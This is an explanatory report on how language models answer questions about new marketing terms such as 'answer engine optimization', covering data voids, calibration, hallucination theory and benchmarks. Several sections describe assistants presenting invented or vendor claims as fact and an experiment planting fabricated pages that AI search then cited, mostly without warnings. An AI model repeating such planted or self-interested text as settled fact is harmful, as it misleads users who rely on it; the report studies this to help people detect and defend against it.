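# How language models should answer questions about new terms known mainly from marketing

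## New marketing terms and why they are hard for a language model

Companies often coin phrases for the things they sell, and at first most of the writing about a new phrase comes from people who profit from its spread. Suppose the owner of a small online shop is offered "answer engine optimization" for a monthly fee. She asks an AI assistant what the phrase means and whether the service is worth buying. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from a huge body of text. Sellers wrote most of the material the model could use to answer her, even though her question looks like a request for a dictionary definition.

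One way an assistant can fail a user who asks about a new marketing term is to repeat the sales text as fact. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The seller invented the name, so the only pages about it are the seller's own, and the assistant turns them into a confident reply with citations.

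The other failure is to refuse to discuss something real, or to deny that it exists. In January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about the US attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the question to a mix-up, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. This example is a news event rather than a marketing term, but a shop owner is just as badly served when a model tells her that a service she has been invoiced for doesn't exist.

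Fixing one failure can easily make the other worse. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions such as "What is X?" about terms that do not exist. It counts an answer as an abstention if the model expresses uncertainty, admits ignorance or asks for more context. Scored on those questions alone, a model that declined everything would get full marks, but it would be useless to the shop owner.

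### How a model comes to know a term

A model can learn a term in training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large collection of text well. It learns a term well when the term occurs in thousands of documents, but learns little or nothing about one that occurs in only six press releases. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on dated facts, gives the reported cutoffs of some older models as October 2023 for GPT-4o, December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B and September 2024 for GPT-5. In *Answer Engine Optimization* (2026), the search consultant Jason Barnard dates his phrase "assistive agent optimization" to 2025, so all of these models would probably be unable to explain it without outside help.

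In retrieval, software fetches documents when the user asks a question, usually by web search, and gives them to the model as material for its answer. Google explains in its guide for website owners that its AI answers rely on its ordinary search ranking to find relevant pages. The model may also turn one question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might produce searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

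Retrieval gives a model access to pages published after its training cutoff, but it does not change who wrote them. A model that can search also does not always do so. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT Wired's Venezuela prompt on 5 January, two days after the attack, and got the correct answer, drawn from the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* therefore attributes the earlier denial to inconsistent decisions about when to search rather than to stale data.

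### Confidence and accuracy

Both failures are errors of confidence. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. If only 50% are true, the model is overconfident, and if 90% are true, it is underconfident. Models can make either error, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* checks for both by comparing how often a model gets facts right with how often it claims to know them.

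An invented example shows why this matters for marketing terms. Vendors' pages make 200 claims about many new terms. 95 of the 100 claims that explain what a term means are true, compared with 40 of the 100 that describe what the product achieves.

| How the model treats the claims | Result |
|---|---|
| States all 200 with 95% confidence | Well calibrated on meanings, 55 points overconfident on results |
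| Refuses to discuss any of them | Makes no false claim, but withholds 95 true explanations |
| States all 200 with 67.5% confidence | Calibrated overall (135 of 200 are true), but no help in telling good claims from bad |
| States meanings with 95% confidence and results with 40% | Calibrated on both, and useful |

The third row is easy to overlook. A buyer needs the model's confidence in each claim to match the evidence for that claim, which is harder to achieve than calibration on average. The shop owner, for example, might get a firm answer to her first question and a tentative one to her second.

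### Data voids

Thin, self-interested material was a problem before chatbots. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls that in 2016 she was reading forums whose members discussed how to beat Google by capturing search terms that few people used. She recalls that Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups build on the same techniques.

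Golebiewski coined the name "data void" in May 2018. That month, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) used it in *Data Voids* to describe search terms for which the relevant data is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Whoever publishes first on such a term dominates the results. They listed economic motives for exploiting a void alongside ideological and political ones, so the concept covers sales campaigns as well as propaganda.

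Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest in which a company called DarkBlue offered prizes for getting a page to the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. Many search specialists competed, but the blogger Anil Dash beat them with a single post because he already had a reputation with Google and his readers linked to it. His post still ranked first fifteen years later. Because the phrase had no meaning, no page could be more accurate than another, and Google could rank them only by signals such as links and reputation.

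Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five kinds of data void in the October 2019 version of their report. Guerra and colleagues take the examples below from that version.

- Breaking news: people search for a name before reporters have published anything solid, as after the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, when false claims blaming left-wing groups got there first.
- Strategic new terms: manipulators invent a phrase, build up a stock of pages around it and then push it into wider use, often through the news media.
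- Outdated terms: authors abandon an expression before searchers do, and hostile writers supply the fresh pages, as happened with "social justice".
- Fragmented concepts: different wordings for one subject lead to separate bodies of material, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018.
- Problematic queries: loaded questions, such as whether the Holocaust happened, bring up bad pages when serious authors have not addressed them in those words.

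Marketing phrases belong with the strategic new terms. The best-known of these, "crisis actors", shows why timing matters. Members of conspiracy forums coined it after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School as a name for the survivors and parents. They and others published material under the phrase for years while major news outlets ignored it. In 2018, after the Parkland school shooting, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed a student, David Hogg, to let him deny the theory. More outlets then used the phrase, and people searched for it. In nearly every kind of search, they found the conspiracy pages first, until debunking videos began to overtake them.

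Independent writers have little reason to cover a phrase that nobody uses, so only its coiner writes about it until it finds an audience. Search engines are also less able to correct this. In a passage that Nieman Lab quotes, Golebiewski and boyd judge that search engines can deal with problematic queries and forgotten terms much more easily than with strategic terms or breaking news.

Software vendors usually have different aims from conspiracy forums. In her 2024 essay, boyd notes that new brands have long looked for a unique web address and a search term "they could squat on". The manipulators seemed different to her because they didn't want to draw traffic to a single site or become famous for creating a phrase. Vendors usually want both, which at least makes them easier to identify.

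Some of them discuss the tactic openly. Profound, which sells software for getting brands into AI answers, argues in *AEO vs GEO* for the name "answer engine optimization" (AEO) over "generative engine optimization" (GEO). It calls GEO "not ownable" because a Google search for "geo" already brings up a US government health site and a Wikipedia entry. The concept of a data void has itself become marketing advice. In *Data Void*, the public relations firm 5WPR tells brands that whoever fills a gap first tends to shape what people see.

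### Who explains "answer engine optimization"

AEO is a real practice with a market, and the phrase is about nine years old, so independent writers have had plenty of time to write about it. But a web search for its definition in December 2026 returned 20 pages, and judging by site names and opening text, about 14 came from companies that sell AEO or search engine optimization (SEO). SEO is the older trade AEO grew out of, and it aims to make pages rank higher in search results. None of the 20 pages came from a news outlet or a scholarly publisher.

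Two of the remaining pages came from analyst firms, which sell advice on such matters. *What Is Answer Engine Optimization?*, from the course seller Coursera, reads like a neutral lesson, but its first key takeaway is a figure from Semrush, which sells SEO tools. *AEO vs GEO* had a University of Illinois web address but read like company text, so an assistant that trusted university domains would have mistaken it for scholarship.

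The history of the phrase also leads back to a seller. Barnard writes that he coined it in 2017, and he presents his page as the canonical reference on his company's site for the original meaning. The page also promotes the company's product. *Answer Engine Optimization*, by his company Kalicube, gives both 2017 and 2018 as the year.

For independent support, Barnard cites a February 2018 trade article, Search Engine Watch's *The rise of Answer Engine Optimization*, which he says quotes him as the originator of the phrase. The article quotes him at length, but it concerns voice search and reports on a webinar he gave with an employee of the review site Trustpilot. It doesn't credit anyone with the phrase, and says only that the strategy "has come to be known as AEO". Barnard may well have coined it, and he also cites a 2017 white paper, but the article doesn't show that he did.

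Models have begun to write some of these pages. Kalicube has published a report on the field's "top global experts", which it labels in *Answer Engines* as entirely the output of Google's Gemini. A later model that searches for AEO experts can now retrieve Gemini's answer from the website of a company with a stake in the result.

Google and Forrester have both published sceptical accounts. In May 2026 Google's guide described optimizing for AI search as "still SEO", as Search Engine Journal reported, and Google tells site owners that many of the "hacks" sold as AEO and GEO do not work. Forrester's *SEO's Hype-Fueled Move To The Center Of The Marketing Mix* calls AEO "significantly, but not fundamentally" different from SEO, and argues that startups exaggerate the gap to make room for their products. Google and Forrester have their own interests, but they don't share the AEO vendors' interest,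 and the shop owner would want to hear from them before she paid.

### What a synthesised answer hides

If she had looked at the list of 20 links herself, she would have learned a good deal about the sources from names such as Ranktracker, Seologist and AEO Engine before opening any of them. Guerra and colleagues point out that readers can see an odd mix of blogs and forums, and the absence of reputable sources, on a results page, while a model's answer hides those warning signs. Thirteen of the 20 pages define AEO as a "practice" in much the same terms, and when a model condenses them into one smooth sentence, the vendors' agreement reads like a dictionary entry.

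Search results pages were never a strong defence. boyd recalls that, at the time of the original work, search engines never indicated that they had too little information. Google has since added warning banners for searches whose results it judges to be low-quality, low-relevance or rapidly changing. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines these banners using 1.4 million queries. The banners can help only readers who see the results page.

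Citations can make up for some of this loss only if readers follow them, and few do. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports a Pew Research finding that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Links may even do harm. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links raised trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or invented.

The quality of an answer's writing also reveals little about the quality of its sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded assistant designed to answer questions about the EU before a referendum. Experts objected to a cited source in over a third of the web-search answers they checked, nearly always because they distrusted it or found it irrelevant. Some of those answers were still fluent and on topic. As *Signals, Evidence,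 and Context* (2026) notes, readers depend on the assistant for the claim, the name of the authority behind it and the description of the evidence. Most readers will never learn what the assistant leaves out about its sources.

### The steps of the task

For a question like the shop owner's, the work runs in this order:

1. The assistant notices that the term is new to it, or that what it learned in training may be thin or out of date.
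2. It searches, and looks beyond the coiner's own pages.
3. It sorts the results by who wrote them and what the writers stand to gain, traces copies back to their origin, and weighs what is left.
4. It words the answer so that confidence follows the evidence claim by claim, and tells the user where the evidence is weak.
5. Developers build these habits into the model's training and into the software that fetches pages.
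6. Testers try the system on real new terms as well as invented ones, so that neither repeating everything nor refusing everything earns a good score.

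## Telling whether the model knows the term

To decide whether to search, an assistant needs some idea of what it learned in training about the shop owner's phrase. It may have learned nothing, a few sentences in the coiner's own words, or a meaning that has since changed. In the last two cases, it will recognise the phrase but know little about what the owner is being sold.

### What training leaves behind

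A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a new term. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define an "effective" cutoff for each source in the training data, such as an encyclopedia, as roughly the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. They estimated effective cutoffs by testing models on successive dated versions of the same material, and found that these often differ drastically from the stated cutoff. They traced the gap partly to old pages that turn up in new crawls of the web, and partly to difficulty removing near-duplicates. A model with a 2024 cutoff may therefore have information about some subjects that dates mainly from well before 2024.

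Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't solve this, because it may give the wrong date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated events and finding the point where their answers stop being accurate. Grok-4, a model from xAI, did well on events up to late 2024, after which its accuracy dropped and its refusals rose sharply. That fits the November 2024 cutoff that xAI declares. But when the testers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023, a year too early. That error is fairly harmless, because it only leads to unnecessary searches. A model that placed its cutoff a year too late would have more reason to answer without searching, even about terms that appeared after its training data ended.

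News events are also an easy case, because a major one produces thousands of articles within a week. But a model can miss a small vendor's phrase entirely, even if the vendor coined it two years before the training cutoff.

The few mentions of a new term that do get into the training data may all come from the company that coined it. Training doesn't keep a record of who wrote each sentence, so a model usually can't report that everything it learned about the term came from that company.

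The meaning of "answer engine optimization" has also changed. The February 2018 trade article about it concerned voice search, but vendors now sell it as a way to appear in chatbots' answers. A model that learned the phrase mostly from older pages could fluently describe a different service from the one on the owner's invoice.

### Why a model invents what it has rarely seen

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why a model makes things up about rare subjects. The result applies to base models, which have learned to predict text and have not been tuned further. It covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a vendor's launch date. It doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule.

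The argument runs as follows:

1. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and divide by the number of documents. This share is a good estimate of how often new text from the same source will contain a fact that the training data lacked. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.
2. A good predictor of text has to leave about that much probability for facts it hasn't seen, because new text really will contain them.
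3. The model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods. When it writes text of its own, nearly all of that reserved probability therefore goes to false statements.

In the simplest version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

> share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of documents)

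Suppose there are a million documents with one fact each, and half of those facts appear only once, the share Kalai and Vempala imagine for posts about people's lunches. Suppose also that there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The bound is then 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.4927, so at least 49% of the model's statements of this kind will be false. If only 5% of the facts appear once, the bound drops to about 4%. With 100 documents instead of a million, the last term alone is 0.7, so the bound is negative and gives no information.

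Here, "calibrated" means that the statements a model generates with a given probability make up about that share of real text. It doesn't refer to the confidence a model expresses to a user.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. It assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. It also assumes that no unseen fact is far likelier than the rest and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these idealized conditions to show that errors arise even under them. They think real prompts may make errors more likely, since a prompt can presuppose something false, such as the existence of "The 15 Elves of San Salami".

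*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two implications of the theorem: that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods, and that it produces them at about the rate at which unseen facts occur. It also shows that, without the assumption that unseen facts are about equally likely, the error term grows with the size of the collection, and the bound guarantees nothing once the collection is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements.

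In the example above, a miscalibration of 0.2 would lower the bound from 49% to 29%. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this effect in controlled experiments by pushing a model towards facts it had learned well. The model became less calibrated and produced fewer false statements.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple counts of the training data can predict how often a well-calibrated model will err. These counts are harder to interpret for marketing terms. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to academic papers to appear more than once, because authors publish to advertise their work, so their theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. Vendors advertise more than academics do, and a definition may appear on forty sites, but developers delete duplicates before training and may reduce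 the forty copies to one. The price, the launch date and the result of one customer's trial are more likely to appear only once, so a base model would tend to make them up.

The theorem also assumes that the training data is true. If a vendor's false claim appears often in that data, a model can repeat it without inventing anything, so a low hallucination rate in this sense would give the shop owner little assurance that the model's answer is true.

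The theorem also doesn't show that the assistants people use must hallucinate, a point Kalai and Vempala stress. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they tune it on examples and feedback. This can reduce false statements but make the model somewhat less calibrated. It can also teach the model to decline to answer, which base models rarely do because writers seldom stop mid-sentence to say they don't know.

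### Signals inside the model

To decline at the right times, a model needs some internal sign of which names it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at any moment.

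Across all four types, some features fired almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best "known" feature fired on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features also fired more often on 283 song titles from after the models' cutoff, which are more like new terms.

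The features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they raised the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every time, and when they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model give invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

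*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person. But when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he hadn't written. The researchers' explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name well enough to switch off the refusal, but didn't know his papers well enough to answer.

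A half-familiar marketing term could go wrong in the same way. The model recognises the name, the refusal switches off, and the model gives a plausible description instead. The "Turquoise Submarine" result is mildly encouraging, because both words are ordinary and the feature still marked the combination as unknown. But that phrase is a distortion of a very famous title, so the result may not extend to "answer engine optimization", which isn't a variation on a known name. Ferrando and colleagues also left out the entities that fell between "known" and "unknown". A term with six promotional mentions would probably fall there, so their results are least informative about the cases that matter most here.

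### Tests with invented material

In April 2025 people noticed that Google's AI summaries explained sayings that nobody had ever used. Wired reported on the best-known example, "you can't lick a badger twice", which the summary explained as meaning that you can't trick the same person a second time. That is quite a good reading of the words, but the summary presented a guess as the accepted meaning of an existing saying. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with a phrase from a sales email.

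Models do badly with fabricated medical terms too. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented item in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to discourage this cut the average from 66% to 44%. The task was harder than a direct question about a term, because the invented term sat among realistic details and nobody asked whether it was real.

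BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, covers more models. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, describes it as 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, each using real terminology in a structure that looks legitimate. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

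| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

Developers have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how current assistants behave. Anthropic's models improved from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91%, while Google's latest entry scored lower than the one before it. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 is bigger than Qwen 3.5 and did far worse. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability and shouldn't expect it to come from size alone. That seems right, though the scores don't show which part of the training made the difference.

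Extra reasoning before answering often didn't help models notice that a question made no sense. Arena reports that it made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic, and suggests this is because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they get. An independent analysis, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, compared 25 pairs of the same model at different reasoning levels. Reasoning improved the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. The losses were mostly among models from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. These results are too mixed to show that reasoning is usually harmful across the whole set.

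The critique also makes the more basic objection that the rubric gives zero to an answer that recognises the nonsense as a metaphor and then works with it. A model that spots the problem and still tries to help can therefore score the same as one that notices nothing. For example, all three judges gave zero to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer to a question that used the invented phrase "Fiduciary Intensity". The model had said that this "is not a standard legal term", then proposed a definition and built a scoring system around it.

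A search for explicit wording such as "not a real concept" found 194 matches among the 3,242 failed answers, or about 6%. The search probably missed some objections, since only a third of the answers that clearly pushed back used such wording. According to the critique, the rubric also explains part of the reasoning result, because reasoning made most models outside Anthropic write longer answers, and the judges mark an answer down when its helpful part outweighs its objection.

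The critique accepts one good argument for the rubric, which is that a user who receives a detailed plan based on a fabricated concept may believe in the concept, whatever the model noticed along the way. This argument is strong when the question is incoherent, but weaker for marketing terms, because most of them refer to something. A good answer to the shop owner could start with "This isn't a standard term, but the seller seems to mean the following." A model trained to get top marks on nonsense questions might learn to say only that the term isn't standard, without explaining what the seller seems to mean.

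The benchmark is also an imperfect match for new terms. It uses 13 techniques for making nonsense, according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*. One of them, "plausible nonexistent frameworks", is close to invented jargon, but others, such as misapplied mechanisms, test whether a model understands concepts it already knows. And because every question is nonsense, the score doesn't show whether a model also rejects real new terms.

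### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted an invented term where models could find it. In early 2024 she and her team made up bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly came from the blue light of screens and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that few of her students knew where language models get their data, and she wanted a clear example they could follow through the whole system.

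She expected models to give weight to universities and named researchers, so she invented both. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer reviewed.

A careful reader would have seen that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". Neither his university nor its city exists. At least one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* gives the papers' funder as the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad.

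Chatbots described the condition as real anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real causes, then bixonimania once she had ruled those out.

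An article in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania, which is fake, as an emerging condition. This gave later readers and models a much more respectable source to rely on. The journal retracted the article in March 2026, and the server has taken down both preprints.

The published accounts of the case don't show whether the chatbots learned about the fake disease in training or from live information on the internet. Osmanovic Thunström presents the case partly as proof that two blog posts and two papers can get a fake disease into a model's training. She chose her method with Common Crawl in mind, a non-profit collection of web pages that many developers train on. But in the same interview she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet.

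The dates partly show where the replies came from. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April. Microsoft and Google are very unlikely to have collected that material, trained new models on it and released them by the end of April, so the April replies almost certainly came from live search or, in some cases, from a model building on details in the question. Replies from 2025 could have come from training or live search. None of the three accounts mentions asking the same models again with search switched off, which would be the obvious test. All three describe the same experiment, and Smithsonian magazine takes the chatbots' replies from a report in Nature, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence.

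The remedy depends on how the model encountered bixonimania. If the model learned the name in training, the name would be familiar, and the internal signals that Ferrando and colleagues describe might suppress a refusal. If the model found the name through search, it could have identified the term as new and evaluated the papers more critically.

### Checks before answering

A developer without access to a model's internals can test whether it has learned a fact by asking it the same question several times, in separate conversations with search switched off, and comparing the answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing. Ten attempts to define a nonsense word such as "velmorcing", for example, should produce many different meanings. Kalai and Vempala cite several earlier studies that identified invented statements using only the model itself,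 in some cases by asking it further questions.

The check breaks down when a term consists of familiar words. Anyone who understands "answer", "engine" and "optimization" can work out roughly what the phrase means, and a model can do so ten times out of ten without ever having seen it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tries the check on 100 terms the model knows and 100 it doesn't:

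| Type of unknown term | Known terms with consistent answers | Unknown terms with consistent answers | Share of consistent answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 95 | 10 | 10 of 105, about 10% |
| Phrases made of familiar words | 95 | 90 | 90 of 185, about 49% |

Consistency is good evidence that the model knows a nonsense word, but almost no evidence that it knows a familiar one, because half the terms were unknown to begin with.

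Asking who first used the term, when and in what document is a better test, because the words themselves don't give the answers away. These are arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's sense, so a model that hasn't learned them is more likely to name different people and years on different attempts. But a model can also answer consistently because it repeats one plausible guess or has learned the coiner's own publicity. A model that answered "Jason Barnard, 2017" every time for AEO would have shown only that it had learned Barnard's own account.

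Asking what people called the practice before can also give the shop owner something she can use. If a model connects AEO with SEO, that helps her even if the model knows little else. But familiar words make it easy to find a match even when none exists. A model with no knowledge of "assistive agent optimization" could also classify it as SEO and confidently tell her that there was nothing new in it.

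These checks are therefore much better at showing that a model doesn't know a term than at showing that it does. An assistant has good reason to search if its answers vary or if it can't name the term's first use. Consistent answers are a poor reason to skip the search, especially when the term is made up of ordinary words. An unnecessary search usually takes only a few seconds, so an assistant should search by default for any term known mainly from marketing, even if it looks familiar.

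## What a web search returns for a new term

The further a new phrase has spread, the more likely a search is to find pages other than the coiner's own. Suppose the shop owner's seller also offers "basket empathy scoring", a phrase invented for this example, and no page on the web uses it except the seller's product page.

### From question to answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe AI search as a series of stages. The owner's question would go through roughly these steps:

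1. Rewriting: the software turns her question into one or more queries. If they keep "basket empathy scoring" intact, they favour the seller's page. If they drop or "correct" the phrase, the search may miss that page altogether.
2. Fetching: the search engine returns the seller's page, along with pages that share some of the words, such as articles about abandoned shopping baskets.
3. Ranking: a program scores the pages for relevance and credibility. The seller's page is the best match, because it has the whole phrase in its title. A low credibility score could push it down, but there is no better page about the phrase to take its place.
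4. Selection: the model reads a few of the results and cites fewer still.
5. Synthesis: the model writes "Basket empathy scoring is..." and completes the sentence from the seller's description.

The lone page gains most at the ranking and selection steps, where pages normally compete. Guerra and colleagues studied logs of ChatGPT's searches on hard research questions, covering 229 pages that it cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but didn't cite, so only about 2.4% were cited. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports a similar rate, 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. A vendor's page on an established subject will therefore usually go uncited, but one on basket empathy scoring has no other relevant pages to compete with.

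Rewriting search queries well can help when independent experts have written about the subject. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray (lilyraynyc) describes watching GPT-5.4, then a paid ChatGPT model, research a Google update from March 2026. The model went through six rounds of reasoning, added two specialists' names to its queries and limited some searches to pages by people it had named. The same approach would find nothing on basket empathy scoring, but it would be useful for an assistant to tell the owner that.

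The synthesis step can also produce answers that the linked sources don't fully support. Ray cites a New York Times analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries were accurate 91% of the time, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to sources that didn't fully support them. A link beside a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence came from that page.

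### One page per data void

Guerra and colleagues ran the most direct test of how often a lone page ends up in an answer. They wrote 90 short fabricated claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, covering the five kinds of data void. They kept the 56 that passed their checks, one of which was that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about the claim online. They had ChatGPT write one article of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, and two of the researchers checked every article. The articles looked like ordinary journalism or industry writing and contained no hidden instructions to AI systems.

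The researchers varied how easily search engines could find the pages. They put 20 on a site that was more than six years old and that Google had already indexed, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left search engines to discover.

After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a short question about each of the 56 claims. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses. They counted a page as surfaced if the response cited it, used its content without a link or listed it as a source.

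The pages surfaced in 156 responses, or 31%, and in 144 of these the response cited the page openly. Visibility made the largest difference:

| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site (20 pages) | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google (21 pages) | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

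The zeros probably come from the fetching step, since a model can't cite a page that its search engine doesn't return. They are little reassurance about marketing terms, because a company selling something has a strong incentive to get its site indexed. Without those 15 pages, the overall rate rises to 42%, which is probably a better estimate for a vendor's page.

Before publishing anything, the researchers also asked ChatGPT 23 of the 56 questions. It denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to something real in the other 6. A single page can therefore be enough to make an assistant explain something it had previously said didn't exist.

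#### Results for coined terms

Eleven of the 56 claims concerned newly coined terms, such as "Ghost Equity Clauses", meaning promises of startup shares that disappear through obscure contract wording. Across all eleven terms, the page surfaced in a total of 33 of 99 responses. Three of the terms were on unsubmitted sites and never surfaced, so the rate for the other eight was 33 of 72, or 46%.

All eight coined terms surfaced at least once, but rates varied widely. "Mandate Skew Index", a supposed measure of the gap between a party's votes and its power, surfaced in 7 of 9 responses, and "Sidewalk Rule Patching" in only 1. As a group, coined terms were not significantly more or less exposed than the average void. False claims attached to breaking news surfaced most readily, and loaded conspiracy questions least. Differences between individual voids accounted for more than a third of the variation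 that the researchers' factors did not explain, so the results are a poor basis for predicting what will happen with any particular term.

If only one website uses "Ghost Equity Clauses", an assistant serves the user well by reporting that site's definition and saying it found no other source. How often the models gave some warning is therefore more important than how often they surfaced such a page.

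#### Warnings and sceptical questions

Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, only 40 (26.8%) included any warning or hedge about the page. A phrase such as "not an official source" was enough to count.

| Tone of the question | Page surfaced | Warning, when the response cited or used the page |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |
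| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |

Sceptical questions made warnings significantly more likely. They had no clear effect on whether the page surfaced, although the study could rule out only large effects. Even when the question expressed doubt, most answers that relied on the page gave no warning. ChatGPT did best, with warnings in 7 of 13 such answers, while Gemini warned in 5 of 17. The samples are small, and the companies have since released newer models, so this gap may no longer hold.

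The shop owner asked her question in a neutral tone, which drew the fewest warnings. If she also pasted in the seller's email, she could make the planted page more likely to appear. When the researchers added two more phrases from that page to their neutral questions, it appeared in 65 of 168 responses instead of 52, presumably because the search had more words that only the planted page contained.

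#### The null result for page-level optimisation

Rijo defines generative engine optimization (GEO) as shaping content so that AI answer engines retrieve, cite or name it. Much of the research on GEO concerns how a page is written. Guerra and colleagues tested five features together, including statistics, references to outside sources and an early summary. They used all five on 46 pages and none on the other 10.

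The features had no detectable effect on whether a page appeared in the search results. The test could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect because the comparison group had only ten pages.

This differs from what the same researchers found for ordinary research questions, where ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite pages with statistics and references. The most likely explanation is that these features help a page compete with other pages, and a page in a data void has no competitors. If so, an assistant can't assume that a promotional page will look over-optimised, since plain writing would have worked about as well.

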